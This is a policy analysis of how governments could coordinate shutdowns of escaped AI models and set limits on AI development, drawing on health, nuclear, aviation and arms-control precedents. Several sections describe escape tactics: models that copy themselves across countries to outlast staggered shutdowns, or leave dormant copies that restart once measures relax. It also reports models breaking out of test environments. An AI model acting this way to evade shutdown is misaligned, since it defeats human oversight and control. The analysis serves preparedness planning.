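| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020, a week after a divided committee had met without a declaration | Many governments did little until March, when the WHO began to call the outbreak a pandemic |
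| Mpox in Africa | 14 August 2024, a day after the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) declared a continental emergency | The two bodies launched a joint plan in September, with one budget of nearly $600 million |

A declaration draws attention and can help release money, but it does not put anybody in charge of the response. In the first two emergencies, dozens of governments restricted travel although the WHO had advised against it. In 2020, the word "pandemic" had no legal force under the regulations, yet it seems to have prompted more government action than the formal declaration had.

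Africa CDC and the WHO each declared mpox an emergency. The WHO had already called its committee for 14 August and begun preparing emergency approval of vaccines, so Africa CDC's declaration shouldn't be credited with hurrying it. But having two declarations did no visible harm, because both bodies then worked from the same plan. With rival plans, they could have sent scarce vaccine doses to the same places.

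### Nuclear accidents after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power plant had found radioactive contamination on their shoes. Five months later, governments adopted two conventions through the IAEA.

Under the notification convention, a state must report an accident "forthwith" if radioactive material is likely to cross a border and could affect another country's safety. It can tell the affected states directly or through the IAEA, which passes the report on. Every party names a contact point, which must be available around the clock, as must the IAEA. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but are not required to.

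The assistance convention covers requests for experts and equipment. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the state that requests foreign help has overall direction of it within its own territory. This settles in advance who is in charge, but it works best when the emergency is in one place.

Even then, governments can give conflicting advice. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Japan evacuated people within 20 km of the plant, while the United States told its citizens to stay at least 50 miles (80 km) away.

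A duty to notify also does little if a state denies that anything happened. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected harmless amounts of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied any accident there, and no state reported one. Independent monitoring revealed the release, as it had at the Swedish plant in 1986, but nobody could make the responsible state explain the source.

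In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) cite Chernobyl as a disaster that made agreement possible. They suggest that governments draft AI treaties now for use after a crisis. That would save time, but a treaty adopted after the first uncontrolled AI system appears might be too late to help with that system.

### Airspace over wars

On 17 July 2014, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Three days earlier, Ukraine had closed the airspace there up to 32,000 feet. MH17 was flying at 33,000 feet, and about 160 other airliners crossed the region that day.

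Only Ukraine could close that airspace to everyone, because each state controls the airspace above its own territory. Other states could keep their own airlines out, and any airline could choose another route. A few airlines had done so, but most relied on the fact that the route was open. Ukraine also had a reason to hesitate to close it, since airlines pay fees to cross a country's airspace.

In April 2015 ICAO opened an online repository where states could post warnings about conflict zones. Before publishing a warning, ICAO let the state whose airspace it covered comment on it. Only a handful of states posted warnings, and ICAO closed the repository within a few years. Airlines went back to collecting warnings from individual governments and from EASA, which publishes its own bulletins.

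The repository was shared among states, and it failed mainly because few of them posted warnings in it. A warning can offend the country it concerns and may reveal what a government's spies know. Warnings that states issue on their own have not solved the problem either. On 8 January 2020 Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and left its airspace open. The FAA banned US airlines from the area within hours, but the ban did not cover a Ukrainian airliner that then took off from Tehran. Iranian forces shot it down by mistake, killing 176 people.

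### Who can switch off an AI model?

A US government order has already led a developer to withdraw two models worldwide. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it cut off access for every customer. Its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

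This shows that one government can act quickly when the developer is within its jurisdiction and cooperates. It shows less about loss of control, because the dispute concerned misuse. The government's position was that an outside tester had got past the safeguards on Fable and could get help with a cyberattack. Anthropic said the tester had found only minor weaknesses that other public models could also find. Cutting off customers also doesn't stop a model from running. The order as Anthropic described it would have let the company's American staff keep running both models internally.

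Who can stop a model depends largely on where it runs:

| Situation | Who can stop it | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Customers use it through the developer's servers | The developer, its cloud providers, and governments with legal power over them | The developer disputes the danger, or a government lacks the legal power |
| Only the developer's staff use it | The developer, and its home government if it knows | Nobody outside the company notices the problem |
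| It has copied itself to servers in several countries | Each country, for the machines on its own territory | One country acts late or refuses |
| Anyone can download it | Each person or company that runs a copy | Nobody has a list of the copies |

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed giving ministers the legal power to close data centres if an AI system threatened a catastrophe, Computer Weekly reported. The government rejected the idea in September 2026 and said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), summarising a BBC report, explains that a block inside Britain would do little if the same systems ran elsewhere.

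That is a good reason not to expect a British switch to stop a foreign model. But Britain still has reason to have one, because an escaped model might be running on British servers, which American officials could not order to shut down. In this respect, stopping an escaped model is a weakest-link function, since the last copy may survive in a country that lacks the power to close its own data centres.

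### Models that never leave the company

The AI systems that are hardest to stop may be unreleased ones. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some staff wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

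The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the failures were. But Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that "[k]eeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An internal model may have access to the company's own code and computers and do a lot of work there. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased Anthropic model that staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

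In such a case the developer itself has to be able to stop the model, as developers promised at Paris, since it will usually be the first to know and can act fastest. OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some evaluations after their models broke out of test environments, according to Fortune (2026). However, the developer also loses the most by stopping, and several employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. A government therefore needs a second way to learn of the problem, such as protected whistleblowers or on-site inspectors, and the legal power to order a stop.

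### Why one person may have to set the time

Suppose an escaped model runs on rented servers in four countries and needs an hour to copy itself to a new server. Each country wipes its servers and keeps them off for a day, but each does so on a different day of the week. Although every country has done its part, at least three still have a copy running at any moment, and the model can copy itself back to the fourth as soon as its servers reopen.

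The countries could defeat this model by all shutting it down at the same time, so somebody has to set the time. Somebody also has to decide between stopping a model and studying it when the two conflict. For example, if one country wipes its servers while another is using their traffic to trace further copies, the investigators may not find those copies.

The response to one such incident therefore needs a single decision-maker, at least for timing and for actions that would undo each other. Each country can carry out the shutdown on its own territory, so the response does not need a world agency with its own technicians. Governments could agree beforehand who leads, as with foreign help under the nuclear assistance convention. For example, the developer's home state might lead at first and hand over if most of the copies turn out to be elsewhere.

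Such an agreement would be hard to reach. China would probably not let the United States decide when Chinese data centres close, and the United States would be just as unwilling to take orders from China. For incidents that affect both countries, the two leaders might have to agree by telephone on when to shut data centres down. That is slower than having one commander but much better than four separate shutdowns.

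### Who would call whom?

Treaties give governments lists of emergency contacts for epidemics and nuclear accidents, but not for AI. The Paris Declaration did not create such a list for AI, and OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach went to an inbox for public tip-offs.

Existing channels between allies will help with some incidents. In October 2026, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the British government proposed limiting international information sharing under its cyber security bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). This is understandable for secret information about weaknesses in British networks. But the list leaves out China, and also Japan, which signed the Paris Declaration.

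Wilkinson and colleagues recommend diplomatic back-channels modelled on the Cold War "red phones", and links between technical experts. The links between experts may be at least as useful, because officials can refuse to take a call. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, its defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. Engineers who already knew each other could still exchange the address of an infected server while their ministers were not speaking.

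### What officials did in exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, ran four exercises in 2025 to see how the US government might respond to rogue AI agents. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former officials, played members of the National Security Council. In the scenario, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

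The players' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If AI agents had acted alone, they wanted China to help lock down networks quickly. They could hardly do both, and if they had wrongly blamed China in the first week, they might have lost the help they needed from it in the second. They found a few steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications.

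They also thought the US government was bad at shutting down selected machines. It would need help from the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad, and it had no detailed plan. The exercises are evidence of what experienced people found missing, but they cannot show which plan would work, because the organisers invented the attack and all four groups faced the same one.

European officials had trouble with an earlier step, deciding whether there was an emergency. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional, state-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating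 what they were facing. They depended on the developer's own account of the risks, and international negotiations were too slow to help. The scenario dealt with misuse, but a missing threshold would cause the same delay in a loss-of-control emergency.

There is also no clear, agreed point at which a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, 2025). Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adds that laws and company policies now mention loss of control without a shared, usable understanding of the term. Governments could fix this with a short list of questions like the one in the health regulations. The questions might be whether the developer has lost the ability to stop the model, whether the model has copied itself, whether it has reached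 another country, and whether it is hiding what it does. A government that answered yes to any two would have to notify the others.

### The plans that exist

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 includes AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Britain is at an earlier stage. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said the government was taking "the first steps" towards a plan for cases in which AI agents cause serious harm.

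Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, offers a more detailed plan, which treats accidents and adversaries differently. For accidents, such as many AI agents reacting to each other too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers that act automatically and are easy to reset, like those that halt share trading when prices crash. Against an adversary, meaning a system that works against its operators, officials would take increasingly severe steps, each with approval from a higher level, and keep each step in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

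Emergency responses range in severity from isolating a system in one data centre, to closing groups of data centres and parts of the network, to cutting off electricity across whole regions. The last step could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher reserves it for the most extreme cases and requires very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level.

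This is consistent with the calculation for the five authorities. Any one of them could safely be allowed to pause a single data centre for an hour, but several should have to agree before anyone cuts off a region's electricity. Reaching agreement takes time, and an AI system might spread while five governments are still looking at the evidence. Officials also may not know at first whether they face an accident or an adversary. While they find out, they could start with steps that cause little disruption and can be reversed. They could also decide beforehand who may take the next step if some of the authorities cannot be reached.

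### Giving the all-clear

For the all-clear, the numbers in the example are reversed. Suppose copies of a model survive, and each of the five authorities has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that they are gone. If any one authority can reopen the networks for everybody, they reopen too early 67 per cent of the time. If all five must agree, they reopen too early 0.03 per cent of the time, again provided that the authorities' errors are independent. Requiring agreement can also delay reopening, because any one authority may see a danger that no longer exists.

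Health authorities can manage without agreeing on when an emergency is over. The WHO ended its mpox emergency in September 2025, while Africa CDC kept its own in force some months longer. Aviation regulators likewise let the 737 MAX fly again on different dates. Neither disagreement did much damage, because a cautious authority could continue its own precautions.

Ending the emergency response too early would be more dangerous with an escaped model. Gruetzemacher warns that the model might leave dormant copies on ordinary people's devices, with a program that monitors the news and restarts the copies once governments relax their measures. If one country reconnected its networks too early, a surviving copy could use them to spread to other countries. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" until checks are complete, which would let some services resume sooner.

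Rozenshtein calls the June order against Anthropic a "standardless" letter based on contested facts, and wants Congress to create a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. A developer that does not know what it must show to get its model back has less reason to report the next danger promptly. Every day of a shutdown also costs money, so the countries that lose most will be the first to press for reopening. Governments should therefore agree on the tests for reopening before an emergency, when none of them knows which will lose most.

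## Can rival groups of states set and enforce a limit on AI development?

A limit on development would stop anyone from training a system that nobody yet knows how to control, whereas emergency powers are used after a developer has lost control of a model. In Barrett's terms, such a limit is mutual restraint, which a single reckless developer may be able to ruin for everybody.

### Stopping together and stopping alone

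Suppose two developers, A and B, can each stop or carry on. Each pair of numbers gives A's payoff and then B's:

| | B stops | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A carries on | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both developers do best when both stop, but a developer that stops alone loses its customers and still has to live with whatever its rival builds. Whether both have stopped or both are racing, neither gains by changing course alone, so either situation can last.

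A's best choice depends on how far it trusts B to stop. If A thinks B will stop with probability p, stopping is worth 3p to A on average and carrying on is worth 2p + (1 − p), so stopping is better when p is more than one half.

Larger groups need a lot more trust. Suppose a single developer that carries on spoils the result for everyone who stops. If each of the other n − 1 developers will stop with probability q, independently of the rest, A should stop only if:

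qⁿ⁻¹ > ½

q has to exceed 50 per cent with two developers, 84 per cent with five, 93 per cent with ten, and almost 98 per cent with thirty.

In this game, each developer needs only assurance that the other has stopped, which inspectors could provide. If carrying on alone is worth 4 instead of 2, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A and B each do better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Even certain knowledge that the other side has stopped gives neither a reason to stop. A penalty of more than 1 for carrying on would give them one, but if inspectors catch only one breach in four, the penalty has to be more than 4.

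AI companies tend to describe themselves as players of the first game. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," Bengio told the UN Security Council in September, as Stanciuc reported. The companies can slow down together, but one that slows down alone may fall behind. Governments seem closer to players of the second game. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that thinks this way highly values carrying on alone, so inspectors would probably not be enough to make it stop.

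### Who has to take part

A limit only has to include the parties that could train a dangerous system. There are few of these for now, because the United States and China together have roughly nine tenths of the world's AI computing clusters. The other 190 or so governments matter mainly if they host large data centres or make something that chip factories need.

The group an agreement must cover will grow as development gets cheaper. If algorithms keep becoming six times as efficient each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $167 million in a year, $28 million in two years and less than $5 million in three, even if chips get no cheaper. Perhaps a dozen organisations could spend $1 billion on one experiment, but thousands could spend $5 million. An agreement that covers everyone it needs to in 2026 might therefore miss most of them in 2029. Anyone who steals a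 finished model can skip the training, so members would also have to guard the models they already have.

Governments could respond by admitting more members, but, as calculated above, thirty parties would find it much harder to trust each other than two would. Governments could also try to keep the group small by denying outsiders the means to join.

### Could two agreements do the work of one?

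The United States and China might never sign the same treaty, but each could lead a group of states with its own limit and inspectors.

Something like this happened with nuclear tests. In November 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing, without a treaty or any right to inspect each other. The pause lasted nearly three years. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It began the next day and within two months had tested the largest bomb ever built. The United States carried out a small underground test in mid-September but was not ready for a full series in the atmosphere until the following April.

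Parallel restraint can work for a while, but the side that secretly prepares to end it gains a lead. That danger would be worse with AI because the chips and engineers would still be there during a halt on training, and a developer could probably restart in days.

The limits also have to roughly match. Suppose one group caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations and the other at 10²⁷. Developers in the second group can train models with ten times the compute, which leaves the stricter group in much the same position as a developer that stops alone. Its companies will ask for the higher limit, and its governments will find it hard to refuse, so the higher limit becomes the effective one for both groups. A gap of 20 per cent would hardly matter, since the efficiency of developers' algorithms probably differs by more than that.

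Rival governments can arrive at similar figures without negotiating. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a think tank commentary republished by GCSP, a Geneva security institute, notes that South Korea's AI law and a framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee both use a reference point near 10²⁶ operations, and that the drafters of a bill in the US Congress want a comparable one. The think tank proposes 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations as an international anchor, combined with capability tests.

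Governments use these thresholds to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny. Developers are free to exceed them, which is partly why the thresholds were so easy to adopt. A band is fine for choosing which models to scrutinize, but as a ceiling it would recreate the problem of the two groups, because the top of the band is ten times the bottom.

Two agreements could serve the same purpose as one if they set the same limit in the same unit and changed it on the same day. Each group of states would also need reliable information about what the other was training. This requires a shared definition and some shared records, but not a common organisation. A single treaty would make changes easier to negotiate, but would not by itself make either side keep to them.

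### What supplier clubs delayed and what they missed

A supplier club is a group of states that make something dangerous, or the tools to make it, and agree to restrict sales. Because the club can work without the buyers' consent, it is a tempting substitute for a treaty that every state would have to sign.

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies met in Paris as the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to agree on a list of exports to withhold from the Soviet bloc and, for much of that time, from China. COCOM was not based on a treaty, but a member needed the consent of all the others to sell anything on the list. In the 1980s, Western estimates often put Soviet microelectronics five to ten years behind. COCOM was partly responsible, but nobody can say how much it contributed, because Soviet factories were also bad at making reliable chips in quantity.

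The Soviet Union got around COCOM by theft, by copying Western computers, and by buying from companies that lied about what they were exporting. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold it computer-controlled milling machines for shaping submarine propellers, with control systems from Kongsberg of Norway. The export papers described much simpler machines. COCOM had no inspectors and learned of the sale from a letter by an employee of a trading company involved in the deal. Japan at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials.

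Both sides in the Cold War belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which was unusual for the time. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year seven supplier states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began to meet in London. The two rivals could agree because neither wanted more nuclear powers, even while both added to their own arsenals.

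The group now has 48 members, which license their own exports under common guidelines. Pressure from suppliers closed some routes to a bomb. In 1978, for example, France backed out of selling Pakistan a plant for separating plutonium. But Pakistan was already buying parts for uranium centrifuges from European companies, and these often fell just outside the control lists. Its chief centrifuge engineer, Abdul Qadeer Khan, later ran a network that supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network had components made in Malaysia, which did not belong to the group. The controls may have delayed Pakistan by years, but it tested its first weapons in 1998.

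Neither COCOM nor the nuclear suppliers' club limited its own members. COCOM never required the United States to give up a missile, and the nuclear suppliers that had weapons kept them. A supplier club for AI could similarly keep the number of capable developers down, which would make it easier for those developers to agree on a limit, but the club could not itself provide that limit.

### Chip controls and the San Francisco Declaration

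American controls on advanced chips are the closest thing to a supplier club for AI, although one government writes most of the rules. After the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence.

Until that month, a Chinese company could get around the controls by renting chips in another country. The US Commerce Department then extended the controls to such rentals, as its Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another place on the department's list. Because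 of the risk of diversion, exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, though exports to certain American-owned customers are exempt.

The San Francisco Declaration is an attempt to get allies to share this work. The US State Department's statement of 15 November names ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission expected to sign within days, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the statement and on the Financial Times. Ten days later, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still counted ten signatories.

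| | Members | Common control list | Can one member block another's sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM, 1950–94 | 17 at the end | Yes | Yes, for items on the list |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, since 1975 | 48 | Yes | No |
| San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | 10 at signing | No | No |

The Declaration covers more than chips. Its "sensitive technology" includes software, materials and know-how, and its "critical infrastructure" includes ports and energy systems. The State Department has proposed five working groups, one of them on technology security. But the signatories have not agreed on a list of controlled goods or on binding export limits, so for now the arrangement is much looser than COCOM. The first ten signatories do not include the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, or Taiwan, whose factories make most of those chips. The United States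 added Singapore to the list of countries that need licences in the same week that Singapore signed the Declaration.

China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI, 凤凰网 reports, and Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, used almost the same words. Beijing would say this of any group that shut it out, but excluding China is a real problem because it is one of the two states whose participation matters most to a limit on AI. Chip controls that slow China down also encourage it to make its own chips, and once it can, the suppliers lose their leverage. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s as they tried to build their own supply, though he thought they were "probably many years behind". The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for a verified limit, but this would work only while China still wants the chips.

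### Who rules on a breach?

If a member of an agreement seems to have exceeded the limit, somebody has to find out what happened, name the party responsible and decide on a punishment. Different bodies can do these jobs, and it is much harder to keep deciding on punishments than to keep investigating. The investigations of chemical attacks in Syria's civil war are the best recent example.

Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons in 2013. In 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, sent a fact-finding mission. The mission could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but had no mandate to determine who. In August 2015 the UN Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint UN–OPCW body to name those responsible.

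The joint body blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and Islamic State for mustard gas attacks. In October 2017 it also blamed the government for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that had killed more than 80 people that April. Russia, Syria's ally, disputed the body's methods. On 24 October, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report, Russia vetoed a proposal to extend the body's work. It vetoed two more proposals by 17 November, and the body's mandate ran out.

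No member of the OPCW has a veto. In June 2018 the members voted by 82 to 24, more than the required two thirds, to let the organisation itself name those responsible for chemical attacks. It set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which concluded in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in the town of Ltamenah in 2017.

| Step | Who took it in Syria | What Russia could do |
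|---|---|---|
| Finding the facts | The OPCW's fact-finding mission, from 2014 | Dispute the findings |
| Naming the attacker | The joint UN–OPCW body, 2015–17; the OPCW's own team, from 2018 | End the first with its veto, but not the second |
| Punishing | OPCW members, who suspended Syria's vote in 2021; American, British and French forces, which fired missiles | Block UN sanctions, as it did with China in February 2017 |

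The gap between the last two rows is large. OPCW members voted to replace the investigators about seven months after Russia's last veto, but the strongest penalty they agreed on was taking away Syria's vote. The American missile strike of April 2017 came within days of the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun, months before any international body named the attacker.

An AI agreement would face the same obstacle in a worse form. The United States and China both have vetoes in the Security Council, so the Council could never punish either of them. A majority vote wouldn't help much between two parties either. It may also be hard to identify the violator, because a company that exceeds a limit on rented chips could hide behind a chain of customers. In practice, each side would probably judge the other's compliance for itself, as under New START, and punish violations by racing again.

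That makes reliable fact-finding worth a good deal. Go back to the two developers in the first game, who should stop as long as each thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure that B is complying. A then hears an alarm that sounds for 80 per cent of breaches but also for 5 per cent of honest developers. The chance that B has cheated rises to:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%

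A should now race, although more than a third of such alarms are false. But if a second team with the same error rates investigates independently and finds nothing, the chance of a breach falls to about 27 per cent, and A can keep to the limit. This only requires that both sides believe the second team and that the agreement gives it time to report before either side acts. The team doesn't need the power to punish anyone.

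### What the Security Council heard

On 23 September 2026, France convened the first Security Council meeting to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Three of the speakers asked for rather different things.

Bengio wanted international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, and called for governments to license frontier AI. Under licensing, developers would need a public authority's approval before going ahead. According to Xinhua, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them. Taken seriously, this would be a strict limit, but it does not specify who would judge the evidence. Altman also said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by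 labs in San Francisco alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed common testing standards and a system for states to verify each other's commitments. The ban looks the easiest to achieve, because few governments see any gain in such weapons and the payoffs are close to those of the first game. But it would restrict only one use of AI, so a developer could comply fully and still train a model that it cannot control.

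The United States rejected most of this. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). A year earlier he had told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). Washington also dislikes licensing at home. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing before release but ruled out mandatory licences, according to the GCSP commentary.

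*UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) summarises China's position as a call for shared global governance. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted every country to be free to choose its own AI technology, warned against cliques that force others to take sides, and urged countries to promote open-source models. This position seems more open to a common authority than the American one, but it would not necessarily produce a limit, because no agreement can take back the copies of a powerful model once its developer has published it.

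### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American refusal applied to global bodies and did not rule out deals with China. Two days after the Council met, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that both sides confirmed it. Before the summit, officials had discussed early warnings of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. If the two sides use it, the channel could provide the direct line needed for a joint response to an escaped model.

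Trump and Xi also agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to the White House, they agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), but agreeing on a term does not mean they agree on its definition. They do not seem equally worried about AI, either. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatens humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*).

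When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved. Bessent, who described the agreement, said competition between the two countries would not affect it. He may be right, since generals have little to gain from letting a machine start a war. But the agreement is a poor guide to whether the two countries would accept a limit on training, because each stands to gain a great deal by continuing to train while the other stops.

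Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, but neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026). Like the 1958 pause in nuclear testing, it rests on each side's word. But seismographs and air samples could reveal most nuclear tests from abroad, while a missile looks the same from outside whether a person or a program decided to launch it.

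## What happens when a single authority is slow, captured or abandoned?

A permanent organisation with its own staff, budget and rules can fail, though it looks safer than a promise between two leaders, which can lapse as soon as one of them changes course. It can take years to set up or to act. Companies or donors can capture it, which means bending its decisions to private interests, and a member it depends on can leave.

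*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) looks for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. It treats centralisation as a matter of degree. For example, the World Trade Organization covers most of trade, while hundreds of separate treaties deal with the environment.

They think political power and efficiency favour centralisation. The WTO is so powerful that environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with its rules. No such authority oversaw the environmental treaties, so the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to fix this until 2016. A central body also needs only one secretariat and one set of experts, and poor states and campaign groups have fewer meetings to pay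 for.

Two drawbacks of a single authority are slowness and brittleness. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. An established organisation may be unable to adapt, and its failure could discredit later attempts. One that survives without achieving much can block something better. A single authority must also trade off how many states join against how much its rules require of them. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement of 2015 so that the US president could join without the Senate's consent, and the United States later left anyway.

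Forum shopping and policy coordination give reasons both for and against a single authority. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to venues that suited them, despite developing countries' protests, but campaigners against landmines got their ban by leaving a slow forum for a new one. A central body can keep policies consistent, but many separate trade agreements merged into the WTO without one, though it took decades.

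Cihon and colleagues conclude that the details of the design matter most, and that locking in a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". *Fragmentation and the Future*, a later version of the article, applies the same trade-offs to high-level machine intelligence (machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people) and reaches the same conclusion.

### Eight months and 91 months

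The paper's figures on slowness come from world trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut.

The later round of talks took about 11 times as long as the earlier one, with fewer than seven times as many parties. But the number of pairs that might have to bargain with each other grew much faster than the length of the talks, rising 45-fold from 171 to 7,750. The later round also covered services, farming and intellectual property, and it created the WTO. With only two cases, nobody can separate the effect of more members from that of a longer agenda.

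The figures are decent evidence that large, ambitious negotiations are slow, but they are little evidence of whether a central organisation is slow once it exists. The WHO's experts can choose the next season's flu strains in about a week because nobody has to negotiate first over who will choose them.

### The United States leaves the WHO

President Trump began the US withdrawal from the WHO on 20 January 2025, and it took effect a year later. American law requires the country to pay all its fees before leaving, and it still owed them in May 2025, according to Reuters' *World Health Organization scales back work after funding cuts* (2025).

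The United States had been the WHO's largest contributor. Leclerc (2026), in *World Health Organization at a crossroads*, puts its payments at $1.28 billion in 2022–23, about 16 per cent of the budget. For 2026–27 the WHO cut its total budget by 9 per cent, to $6.2 billion. The base budget, which pays for core work, fell by 14 per cent from the previous two years. The 21 per cent cut often given in news reports compares the base budget with what the WHO had planned to spend.

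Influenza surveillance was disrupted fairly little. In early 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped reporting to two WHO flu databases, according to a WHO official quoted in WebJosh's *U.S. hasn't sent essential seasonal flu data to WHO*. But ASCP's *CDC, FDA Participate In WHO Meeting To Discuss Flu Vaccines* (2025) reports that American agencies took part in that February's meeting on vaccine strains, and that the WHO said they had been contributing information to its network.

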